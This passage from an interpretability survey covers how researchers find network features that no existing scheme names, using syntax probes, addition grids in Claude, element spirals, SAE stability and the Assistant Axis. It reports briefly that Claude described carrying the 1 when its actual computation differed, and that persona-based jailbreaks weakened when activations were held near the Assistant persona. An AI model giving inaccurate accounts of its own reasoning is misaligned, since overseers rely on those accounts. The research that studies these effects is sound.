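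(average of [g(s_{t+1}) − g(s_t)]²) / (variance of g across random states).

The division rules out features that are constant everywhere, which would otherwise satisfy the relation trivially.

Many features would satisfy this relation too. If energy and momentum are conserved, so are their squares and any weighted sum of them. Hänni proposes looking for several uncorrelated features at once, but asks whether the search would return the familiar quantities or mixtures of them. Mixtures would be less of a problem here than in the search for truth, because each would still be a conserved quantity. A feature that could not be calculated from the known conserved quantities might point to an undiscovered conservation law, which a researcher could test on new simulations.

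A researcher can begin this search without knowing the feature's values or having a word for it, but needs to know that something constant is worth looking for. Mu and Andreas's neuron for vertical rails would be a poor target, because nobody knew of a role for vertical rails that could be written as a loss.

### Syntax trees as distances

If relations alone leave too many candidates, researchers can also provide some labels. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, did this for grammar. Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", one link connects "chef" to "was", but the path from "store" to "was" has four links, even though those two words are next to each other. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses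 this example to explain the hypothesis that some linear map B makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

‖B(fᵢ − fⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j.

The researcher trains B to make the two sides as close as possible on sentences that people have parsed. To recover the tree for a new sentence, the researcher connects its words into the tree with the smallest total distance. Suitable maps existed for the language models ELMo and BERT but not for simpler baselines. Hänni regards this as a partly supervised search, because people provide the distances but not the positions of the words in the new space.

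Distances have no direction, so they can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore also requires links of the same grammatical type to point the same way and links of different types to be perpendicular. Even on its own task, the original probe performs worse when linked words are far apart in the sentence or when a type of link connects to more varied words, according to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026).

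Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used a structural probe to look for distinctions missing from the scheme that trained it. They trained probes on trees from Universal Dependencies, a standard annotation scheme, and applied them to questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

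In every version, the scheme places a single link between "him" or "he" and the form of "eat". But the probe's distance between the two words was larger in the second question than in the first, and smaller in the third. This happened in all 13 language models, at most layers. The distances differed from those in the first question by roughly 5% to 20%.

Chen and Chin relate the pattern to phases, which are units of sentence structure in Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. In "he ate", the subject and verb share a phase that "him to eat" lacks, and Chen and Chin suggest that this brings the two words closer together. But in both examples a phase boundary also separates the words, which should move them farther apart. The theory therefore gives a reason for the words to be closer in "he ate" than in "him to eat", but not for them to be closer than in "him eat", unless sharing a phase has a stronger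 effect than the boundary.

Two surface cues could produce the same pattern. The extra word "to" might increase the distance in the second question, and the form "he", which usually marks a subject, might reduce it in the third. To test this, Chen and Chin replaced the activations for the main verb, such as "think", with those for a verb that takes a different kind of clause. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the subject and verb in one direction and another pair, "what" and the subject, in the opposite direction, as the phase account predicts. Surface cues can't explain these shifts, because the words of the sentence stayed the same. The other five models didn't show the opposite movements. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' answers depend on the distinction.

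## Ordering inputs by a scheme to reveal structure it does not name

A search by relations requires researchers to state in advance what the feature must do. A classification scheme can help without such a hypothesis if researchers use it only to organise the inputs. They run the network on every item in a list or every cell of a grid, arrange the activations in the scheme's order and look for a pattern. They may find one that no category describes, such as a stripe across the grid or a circle formed by the activations for successive list items.

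The list or grid should cover its whole subject, since missing items can hide a pattern, and the wording around each item should stay the same. A researcher can plot a single latent's activation directly on the grid. For a whole layer, researchers usually plot only the first few principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. The last step is to change the activations along the pattern and check whether the network's output changes as expected.

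Suppose a latent is active on 26 + 39, 86 + 9, 16 + 79 and 46 + 19. In a list of its strongest activations, these sums look unrelated. On a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, the latent's activations form evenly spaced dots, because the first number always ends in 6 and the second in 9.

### All pairs of numbers up to 99

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such a grid to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They took their latents from a network similar to an SAE that reproduces what the model's neurons contribute at each layer. They gave the model 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted every latent's activation at the equals sign.

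Many of the plots had simple shapes. A diagonal stripe means the latent depends on the sum, and a wide stripe means it depends on the sum only approximately. Regularly spaced dots mean it depends on the final digits. Because the grid is exhaustive, each plot completely describes the latent's behaviour on these prompts, including weak activations.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two routes working in parallel. In one, latents for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a latent for sums near 92. In the other, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a latent for sums ending in 5. Together they select 95. Children also memorise that 6 + 9 is 15, but the school method has no step that estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method, including carrying the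 1, so anyone guided by that answer would have searched the model for a carry.

The grid also shows why the model needs intermediate latents. If the two numbers reach a latent separately, its value before the ReLU is

u(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c,

where p and q are the contributions of the two numbers and c is a constant. It follows that

u(1, 4) + u(2, 3) = u(1, 3) + u(2, 4).

This is the parallelogram equation from the grid of siblings. If the latent is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the latent must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Neither of those equals 5, so a latent for "the sum is 5" can't form in a single step. A latent for the final digits of the two numbers can, because exchanging the second numbers of 26 + 39 and 86 + 9 gives 26 + 9 and 86 + 39, where the first number still ends in 6 and the second in 9.

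The researchers tested the two routes by reversing the sign of selected latents. Reversing the latents for the inputs' final digits disrupted the final-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, while reversing those for approximate size had the opposite effect. The exact answers were harder to explain. Reversing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added final digits of 9 and 9. Reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, although final digits of 6 and 6 would suggest 92.

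The latent for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A person who read only these texts would have struggled to see what they share. The pattern was obvious in the grid, even though neither "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" nor "sum near 92" was one of the grid's categories.

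### Chemical elements on a spiral

A list in a meaningful order can reveal structure in a similar way. In *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, Lei and Cooper (2025) gave several Llama models sentences such as "The atomic number of Al is" for the first 50 elements, in 11 wordings. They stopped at 50 because one of the smaller models sometimes made errors on facts about heavier elements. Chemically similar elements had similar activations in the middle layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, although the prompts mentioned only atomic numbers.

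Lei and Cooper then tested several shapes that the elements might form in activation space. In one of them, an element with atomic number r has the position

(r cos θ, r sin θ, r),

where the angle θ depends on the element's column in the periodic table and makes a full turn over the 18 columns. This is a spiral that widens as it rises, with lithium and sodium at the same angle but different heights.

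To test a shape, they left out one element and fitted a linear map W from the activations of the other 49 to their positions on the shape. (They first reduced the activations to 30 principal components.) If h is the average activation of the 49 elements, z is the position it maps to and f₀ is the missing element's position, the predicted activation is

h + W⁺(f₀ − z),

where W⁺ reverses the map as nearly as possible. They inserted this prediction into layer 20 in place of the activation for the last word of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element" and recorded which number the model gave. For two kinds of three-dimensional spiral, more than 70% of the answers were within 2 of the correct number. Random guesses between 1 and 50 would manage about 10%. Spirals with shuffled atomic numbers or angles did poorly, and so did the 18-step spiral when the prompts concerned the plain numbers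 from 1 to 50.

This is a real prediction, unlike the experiment with the 64 elements known to Mendeleev, because the method never used the missing element's own activations. But it doesn't show that anyone could have discovered the spiral by looking, because chemists had already drawn spiral periodic tables, and Lei and Cooper chose their shapes with these in mind. The test also covers only the atomic number, which is one of the coordinates, so it is stronger evidence for the order of the elements than for the columns.

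### Nuclei by protons and neutrons

In an earlier study, *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that was missing from the formula they used to interpret it. They trained networks to predict up to ten properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N). The networks learned a separate vector for each number. The vectors for successive numbers formed a helix when plotted on three principal components, with the even numbers separate from the odd ones.

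One of the predicted properties was binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together. Physicists have estimated it since 1935 with the semi-empirical mass formula. If A = N + Z is the total number of particles, the formula is

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z).

The terms stand for the volume of the nucleus, its surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, the imbalance between neutrons and protons, and a pairing effect that depends on whether N and Z are even or odd.

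Kitouni and colleagues plotted the principal components of the network's last hidden layer on a grid of N and Z and compared each one with these terms. The largest component rose steadily across the grid, like the volume term. A smaller one alternated between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. Another looked like a staircase, which no term in the formula produces. It closely resembled a correction from nuclear shell theory, in which nuclei are unusually stable if they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. *NuCLR* (2023), a forerunner of the study, had already reported breaks at these "magic numbers" in the vectors for neutrons early in training.

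The staircase is not part of the mass formula. A physicist who knew only the formula could have seen the staircase on the grid and asked what was special about 50 and 82. The researchers could identify the pattern because physicists had known about the shells for decades. They also used the network's components to derive a new formula that was more accurate than the old one but harder to interpret. If the network learned any physics that nobody has named, the new formula may contain it.

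The helix is weaker evidence than the staircase because principal component analysis can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation, if the data change smoothly along a continuum such as time. In these phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the slowest waves account for most of the variation. Kitouni and colleagues reply that a few components preserve most of the network's accuracy and that smoothness alone would not separate even numbers from odd ones. They also fitted a helix to the vectors and altered it. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it made the predicted curves sharper. The network's predictions therefore depend on this arrangement, whatever produced it.

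### Why ordered lists form circles and curves

Language models represent the months of the year in a circle and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from how often words occur near each other. The paper extends the earlier explanation of parallelograms from attributes with two values to continuous attributes such as time.

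They assume that the rate at which two months occur together depends only on the time between them:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j),

where C is some function of distance. January and March would then be related in the same way as June and August.

For example, suppose each of the four seasons has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season. Once we remove what all four share, two directions account for 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 units of variation each. Along one, winter is at 1, summer at −1, and spring and autumn at 0. Along the other, spring is at 1, autumn at −1, and winter and summer at 0. Plotted along these two directions, the seasons lie at equal intervals around a circle, in calendar order. The remaining direction, which separates winter and summer from spring and autumn, accounts for only 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3 units.

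With more items, the directions become waves. Let x run from −1 to 1 over the year. Apart from a constant factor, the coordinates of a month are

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …).

If co-occurrence declines exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months, then for a long list

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where a larger σ means a slower decline. The amplitudes shrink as n grows, so the first two coordinates trace a circle and the later ones add small ripples. A list with two ends, such as historical years, forms an open curve by similar reasoning. These predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of large language models.

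Karkada and colleagues then deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, in the correct order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) The information survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not. So a short list of month names exposed a property, time of year, that affects much of the vocabulary.

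The theory also makes circles and curves less surprising, because any list will form one if its items become steadily less similar the farther apart they are in the list. Phantom oscillations probably arise for much the same reason. A researcher learns more from departures from the predicted curve, such as the staircase at the magic numbers. Strictly, the mathematics applies only to word embeddings. Language models can also use context, and when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

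### A family tree of bacteria

A scheme can also order its items by the distances between them in a tree. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Evo 2 is a model from the Arc Institute that learned to predict DNA sequences. The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches between them in a standard family tree. For each species, the researchers averaged Evo 2's layer 24 activations over random stretches of DNA that covered about 5% of the genome. If they had used the same gene from every species, related species would have had similar activations just because their inputs were nearly identical.

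The researchers linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours in activation space and measured the distance between two species along the shortest chain of links. This distance rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances. Almost all the exceptions involved Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria that have no cell walls and very small genomes. The cause may be that this order is poorly linked to the other species, or that Evo 2 represents it distinctively.

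The researchers also trained a linear map to make the angles between species match their evolutionary distances, much as a structural probe does with distances in a syntax tree. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.98 for the species used in training and about 0.9 for branches of the evolutionary tree held out of training. The ten dimensions accounted for about 70% of the variation in the averaged activations.

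Evo 2 could produce this map without representing ancestry. The frequencies of strings of up to four DNA letters predicted the species' positions with a correlation of about 0.9. Goodfire compares these frequencies to an author's style, which the model could recognise in one passage and use to predict the next. Related species have similar frequencies, so a map based on them looks like a family tree. The tree has no category for this property but still helped to find it, although biologists already knew that such frequencies follow ancestry.

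*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports much weaker results from a small team with four and a half days and one graphics processor. With 2,458 species, the correlation was 0.379 for distances along the links (0.78 in Goodfire's work) and 0.504 for the trained map (0.98 in Goodfire's work). The team thinks data selection is the most likely cause, since their species came from three files of Evo 2's training data and may have covered the tree unevenly. They also mention taking five samples per genome. If each sample was a single stretch of 4,000 letters, the five together covered far less than 5% of a typical bacterial genome, and the averages would have been noisier. The pattern is visible in both studies, but its strength depends a great deal on the inputs.

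### An axis missing from a list of characters

The items in a list need not have an order. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) began with 275 roles that a language model can play, such as gamer, oracle and hive. They had three models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, averaged the activations over the rest, and computed the principal components of these averages.

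In all three models, the first component had roles such as bard, ghost and trickster at one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Lu and colleagues suspected that it measures how closely a character resembles the Assistant, the helpful persona that chat models adopt by default. To test this, they recorded activations while the models answered the same questions without a role. With the most extreme roles on each component placed at 0 and 1, the default persona was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

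They then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all the roles, and added or subtracted it while the models answered. Moving a model slightly away from the Assistant made it more likely to fully adopt a role and stop identifying itself as an AI. Moving it further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. In Qwen and Llama, preventing the activations from drifting too far from the Assistant's end reduced the success of persona-based jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) by about 60%, with little loss of ability on the benchmarks tested.

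The list included "assistant" as a role, but it had no category for resemblance to the Assistant, and the analysis wasn't designed to find one. The second component is a better example of an unnamed feature. In Qwen and Llama, it runs from swarm, hive and egregore (a kind of group mind) to teenager, amateur and procrastinator. Lu and colleagues describe it loosely as a direction from collective to individual, which doesn't explain why procrastinator is at the far end. They put question marks after their labels for the third component, which also differed more between models. They tested only the Assistant Axis by intervention, so the other labels are guesses.

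### What the choice of inputs leaves out

Unlike the methods above, which read activations, the method in *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (Rothenfusser and Blando, 2025) uses a scheme to organise a model's answers. Its "vector ontology" of music has eight dimensions taken from the streaming service Spotify, including energy, danceability and tempo, each divided into six ranges. Rothenfusser and Blando asked GPT-4o-mini to place 50 genres on these dimensions, using 47 wordings of the prompt for each genre. The answers were consistent, with an average of 12.5 different positions per genre out of about 1.7 million. This shows that the model can describe genres in Spotify's terms, but not that it represents them that way, just as Claude's description of carrying the 1 did not reveal how it adds. Because the prompt prescribes the eight dimensions, the answers can't reveal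 any others.

Studies of activations don't restrict the answer in this way, but they can only reveal variation that the inputs contain. If the list of 275 roles had contained only professions, the first component might have separated manual work from office work, and the Assistant Axis might have gone unnoticed. The 50 elements end at tin, so they can't show what happens to the spiral at the lanthanides, which don't fit neatly into 18 columns. The addition prompts only use numbers below 100, so they don't show how Claude handles longer ones.

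Repeating the analysis with a different list is a partial remedy. Lu and colleagues did this with 240 character traits and again found a first component that ran from Assistant-like traits, such as "methodical" and "calm", to traits such as "flippant" and "bitter". However, they had used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up both lists, so the lists could have the same omissions. They suspect that some dimensions of character are missing from their data.

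## When learned features are not systematic

The methods described so far work only if the network's features vary regularly across the categories of a scheme. When they don't seem to, either the network is irregular or the tool used to extract the features has distorted them. Suppose an SAE has latents for red circles, blue circles and red squares but none for blue squares. The network may handle blue squares differently from the other three, or the SAE may have missed an ordinary feature. Training a second SAE on the same network with a different size or different starting values can help to tell which, because only the SAE has changed.

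### Rare concepts often have no latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. For each concept, they gave the model a short text naming it, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude write a description of each. A human rater then judged whether any description singled out the concept. For example, a latent described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify as a latent for Feynman, while one described only as "mid-20th century physicists" would not.

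The missing concepts were mostly rare. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency in the training text exceeded a threshold slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents in the dictionary that ever activate. The largest dictionary had about 12 million active latents, so its threshold was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents.

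If someone drew the periodic table from such a dictionary, the gaps would be at the elements that people seldom write about. The problem is worse for fine grids. If two independent attributes each apply to one token in 10,000, their combination applies to one in 100 million, which is about eight times too rare to have a latent in the largest dictionary. Most cells of the grid would have no latent, even if the network represented them systematically.

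The activations can contain information even when the SAE has no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. They also can't tell whether rarity affects Claude or only the SAE, because both learned from similar text.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

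An SAE starts training from random numbers generated from a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the latents of one SAE one-to-one with those of another to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction it adds to the reconstruction both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner.

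Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents. Two SAEs for the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description of this latent predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the legal category.

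The amount of overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each input. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller SAEs of the more stable type.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated, for each latent i in one of them,

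p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose direction has a similarity of at least 0.7 to wᵢ) / 95.

The average was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% partly because this test leaves out the direction that detects a latent. The dictionaries were also half the size and came from a different model.

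Unstable latents, with p̂ᵢ of at most 0.05, were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents, and "phrase" occurred in 4.1%, compared with 32.0% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, although Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency.

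(Paulo and Belrose found a less tidy relationship with frequency. The rarest latents were mostly unshared, but so were a good number of latents that were active more often than the fully shared ones.)

This complicates any search among the latents that a scheme leaves over. A latent for an arbitrary string of letters will match no category in most schemes, so the leftover latents probably include a disproportionate share that would not reappear with another seed. Training a few more SAEs with different seeds and discarding the latents that fail to reappear is an easy precaution, but it would also have discarded the latent for Supreme Court citations.

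### Different axes for the same plane

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well with no latents in common. Suppose a network places the days of the week on a circle. One SAE might represent the circle's plane with three latents at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every point in the plane is a sum of two neighbouring latents with suitable strengths, so both SAEs reconstruct the circle perfectly. But each latent is at least 60° from every latent in the other SAE, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.5 and none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

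Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of different SAEs pointed in different directions, but each SAE's set occupied much the same region of activation space. A linear classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable latents in one SAE worked about equally well on another, with an F1 of about 0.73. In artificial data whose true features lay in a small subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. In GPT-2, however, the region's effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of the total, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance.

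In GPT-2, for example, Engels and colleagues found a cluster of latents that together trace a circle of weekdays. A researcher who expected a separate direction for each day would find these latents confusing, but plotting their activations in the order of the week reveals the circle. The features are systematic with respect to an ordered list of days but not an unordered one.

Peng and colleagues don't think circles and curves count against features with single directions. They show that a small set of ordinary features can trace a curve if their strengths vary together in the right way, even if their directions are unrelated. In their SAEs, small groups of latents recovered such shapes for dates and web colour codes. A curved feature and a group of single-direction features can fit the same activations, so a curve alone doesn't show what the network's basic units are.

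### Dictionaries that change with size

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. For GPT-2, the SAEs ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already had similar latents, so the same information was counted twice. Removing those similar latents from the smaller SAE removed the double counting. A larger dictionary therefore adds new latents and also replaces some of the old ones with a different description of the same information.

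A larger SAE can combine features as well as split them. Leask and colleagues imagine a network with features for three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each coloured shape, because a blue square then needs one active latent instead of two. A researcher who compared the larger SAE with a grid of colours and shapes would find a latent in every cell. The network has only "blue" and "square" features, but the researcher could easily conclude that it has a separate one for blue squares.

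To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It approximates each direction as a sum of a few others. The direction of a latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This shows that the Einstein direction is close to the sum of those parts, but not that GPT-2 detects Einstein by adding them.

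Small dictionaries can distort features in the opposite way, by combining separate concepts in one latent. In one of Peng and colleagues' 4,096-entry SAEs, a single latent responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. No sensible classification scheme has such a category, so the latent appears to fall outside the scheme. The 131,072-entry dictionary has separate latents for the franchise, the electrical device and the general idea of change, each with an ordinary name.

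### The case for stable features

Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find a unique and complete set of basic units, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with M features of which at most K are active at once, and they call these features atoms. Their uniqueness theorem says that no other dictionary describes all the activations as efficiently:

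- No dictionary can manage with fewer than K active entries per input.
- A dictionary with M entries and at most K active must be the atoms themselves, perhaps in a different order.
- A dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them for some input.

If a network had 1,000 atoms with at most ten active at once, a dictionary of 999 entries would sometimes need 20.

The theorem also assumes that feature strengths vary freely. They don't in the coloured-shapes example, where colour and shape always have equal strength, so the nine latents there don't contradict the theorem even though they need one active entry where the atoms need two. If an input could have "blue" at 0.3 and "square" at 0.9, a latent that always added the two in equal parts could not reproduce it. Whether SAEs invent combinations may therefore depend on how much feature strengths vary.

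The theorem doesn't show that networks have atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is so strong that a reader could take it as evidence against the hypothesis. The theorem also requires an exact description of the activations, whereas an SAE gives an approximate one, usually with far fewer entries than there are features.

Their recovery principle covers this more realistic case. It has the same form as their condition for families of parents and children, but it concerns single atoms. A well-trained SAE with m entries and the right sparsity recovers atom i if

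pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where pᵢ is now the frequency of the atom, T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all but the m most common atoms, and C is again a constant.

The principle guarantees more when the atoms' frequencies fall more quickly. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i² and C is 1, the principle guarantees only that a dictionary of 4,096 entries will recover the 64 most common atoms. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i, as is roughly true of words (Zipf's law), and there are a million atoms, then T(4,096) is more than five times the frequency of the most common atom, so the principle guarantees nothing. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, and in their simulations SAEs recovered many more atoms than it guarantees.

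The experiments were also more favourable than the theorem. Peng and colleagues took the SAEs with 4,096 entries and looked for each direction in all five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 entries. For Gemini's embeddings, 72.6% of the directions had a match in all five, with a similarity of at least 0.7. For Nemotron, another embedding model, 69.4% did. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

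When SAEs were trained on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it, between 26% and 59% of their directions matched. For principal components, which follow whatever varies most in a collection, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary, or 8%, had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more with those of a latent from the other embedding model, Nemotron. These shared latents include one for milkvetch plants and one for the half-angle formulas in trigonometry.

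These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. About 2,970 of the 4,096 directions for Gemini persisted, equal to only 2% of the number of entries in the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues followed the latents that a small SAE learns first, while Paulo and Belrose counted every latent in a large one, including many rare ones. Both results would follow if common features are stable and a large number of less common ones are not, which would also be consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' two groups. But Peng and colleagues tested vectors for whole texts, and they name the activations inside language models as the natural next test.

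### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Better tools would not remove every irregularity, because some are in the network itself. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes language models' arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to some pattern in the numbers and raises the probability of answers that fit it. The model produces a correct answer when enough of these neurons promote it at once. One neuron in layer 30, for example, is associated with results between 4 and 6, and the numbers it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05". The numbers it promotes next most strongly include 948 and 891, which have no obvious connection to 5.

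As with Claude's addition, a search for the columns and carries of school arithmetic would find few matches. But the features could still be fairly regular under a different scheme, because "the result is in this range" and "the result has these digits" are also categories, much like the stripes and dots on the grid of sums.

Learned features could also have gaps under every classification scheme. A network might have a neuron for results from 4 to 6 but none for results from 7 to 9, if other heuristics already handled those well enough. A researcher could not then use the first neuron to predict how the network treats the next range. To find out whether a network has such gaps, a researcher would have to map the heuristics over all possible results and check whether the known ones predict those left out.

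### Fractured representations

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed that ordinary training often produces what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one property also changes others that should be independent of it.

Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used standard training to make other networks draw the same pictures. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. In the trained network, which drew practically the same skull, similar changes distorted the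 picture in ways that made no visual sense.

In a grid of attributes, fracture would show up as a large interaction term. Suppose a network stored "elder" separately for brothers and for sisters, as two perpendicular shifts of the same length. The usual calculation would predict the vector for elder brothers by adding the sisters' shift to the vector for younger brothers. Its error would be √2 times the length of the shift, which is worse than predicting no shift at all, where the error would equal the length of the shift. A researcher can therefore test for this kind of fracture by comparing the two predictions with the measured vector, without knowing how the network stores anything.

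It is unclear how far the skull results apply to language models. The trained network only had to reproduce one picture, so its training did not reward treating the mouth as a separate part, whereas a language model has to use "elder" in a huge number of sentences. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but that is still a conjecture.

### Features that keep track of the text

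Most of an SAE's latents are active on a tiny share of tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of them. These dense latents are hard to interpret from examples, and researchers have suspected that they are by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the part of activation space that the dense latents cover and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the part covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed again, so the dense latents reflect something in Gemma's activations.

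Many of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense because a latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified several functions:

- Some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Others influence how certain Gemma is about the next token, without favouring any particular one.
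- Near the end of the network, some raise or lower the probability of words with a certain first letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

A list of topics would miss all of these features, because they concern Gemma's progress through a text or its next prediction rather than the text's subject. But each is easy to describe once someone thinks of the right kind of category.

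Another group of latents is harder to classify because what they separate changes from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other while Gemma continued a text, then had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the text Gemma was continuing, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

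Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents temporarily mark whichever idea is current, much as "the former" and "the latter" can refer to anything. If so, no category of content will fit them, because what they mark changes from text to text. Comparing their strongest activations across a large collection of texts, as researchers usually do, would produce a list of unrelated subjects. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents instead represent an unnamed feature, some abstract property that holds across all the texts and that nobody has recognised.

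### The strong feature hypothesis

Under the strong feature hypothesis, a network's entire computation consists of directions that each have one understandable meaning. A complete catalogue of these directions would then fully describe the network. The hypothesis goes beyond the strong version of linear representation, which doesn't require the directions to be understandable. Researchers rarely state it outright, but a plan to make a network safe by listing all its features and checking each one would depend on it.

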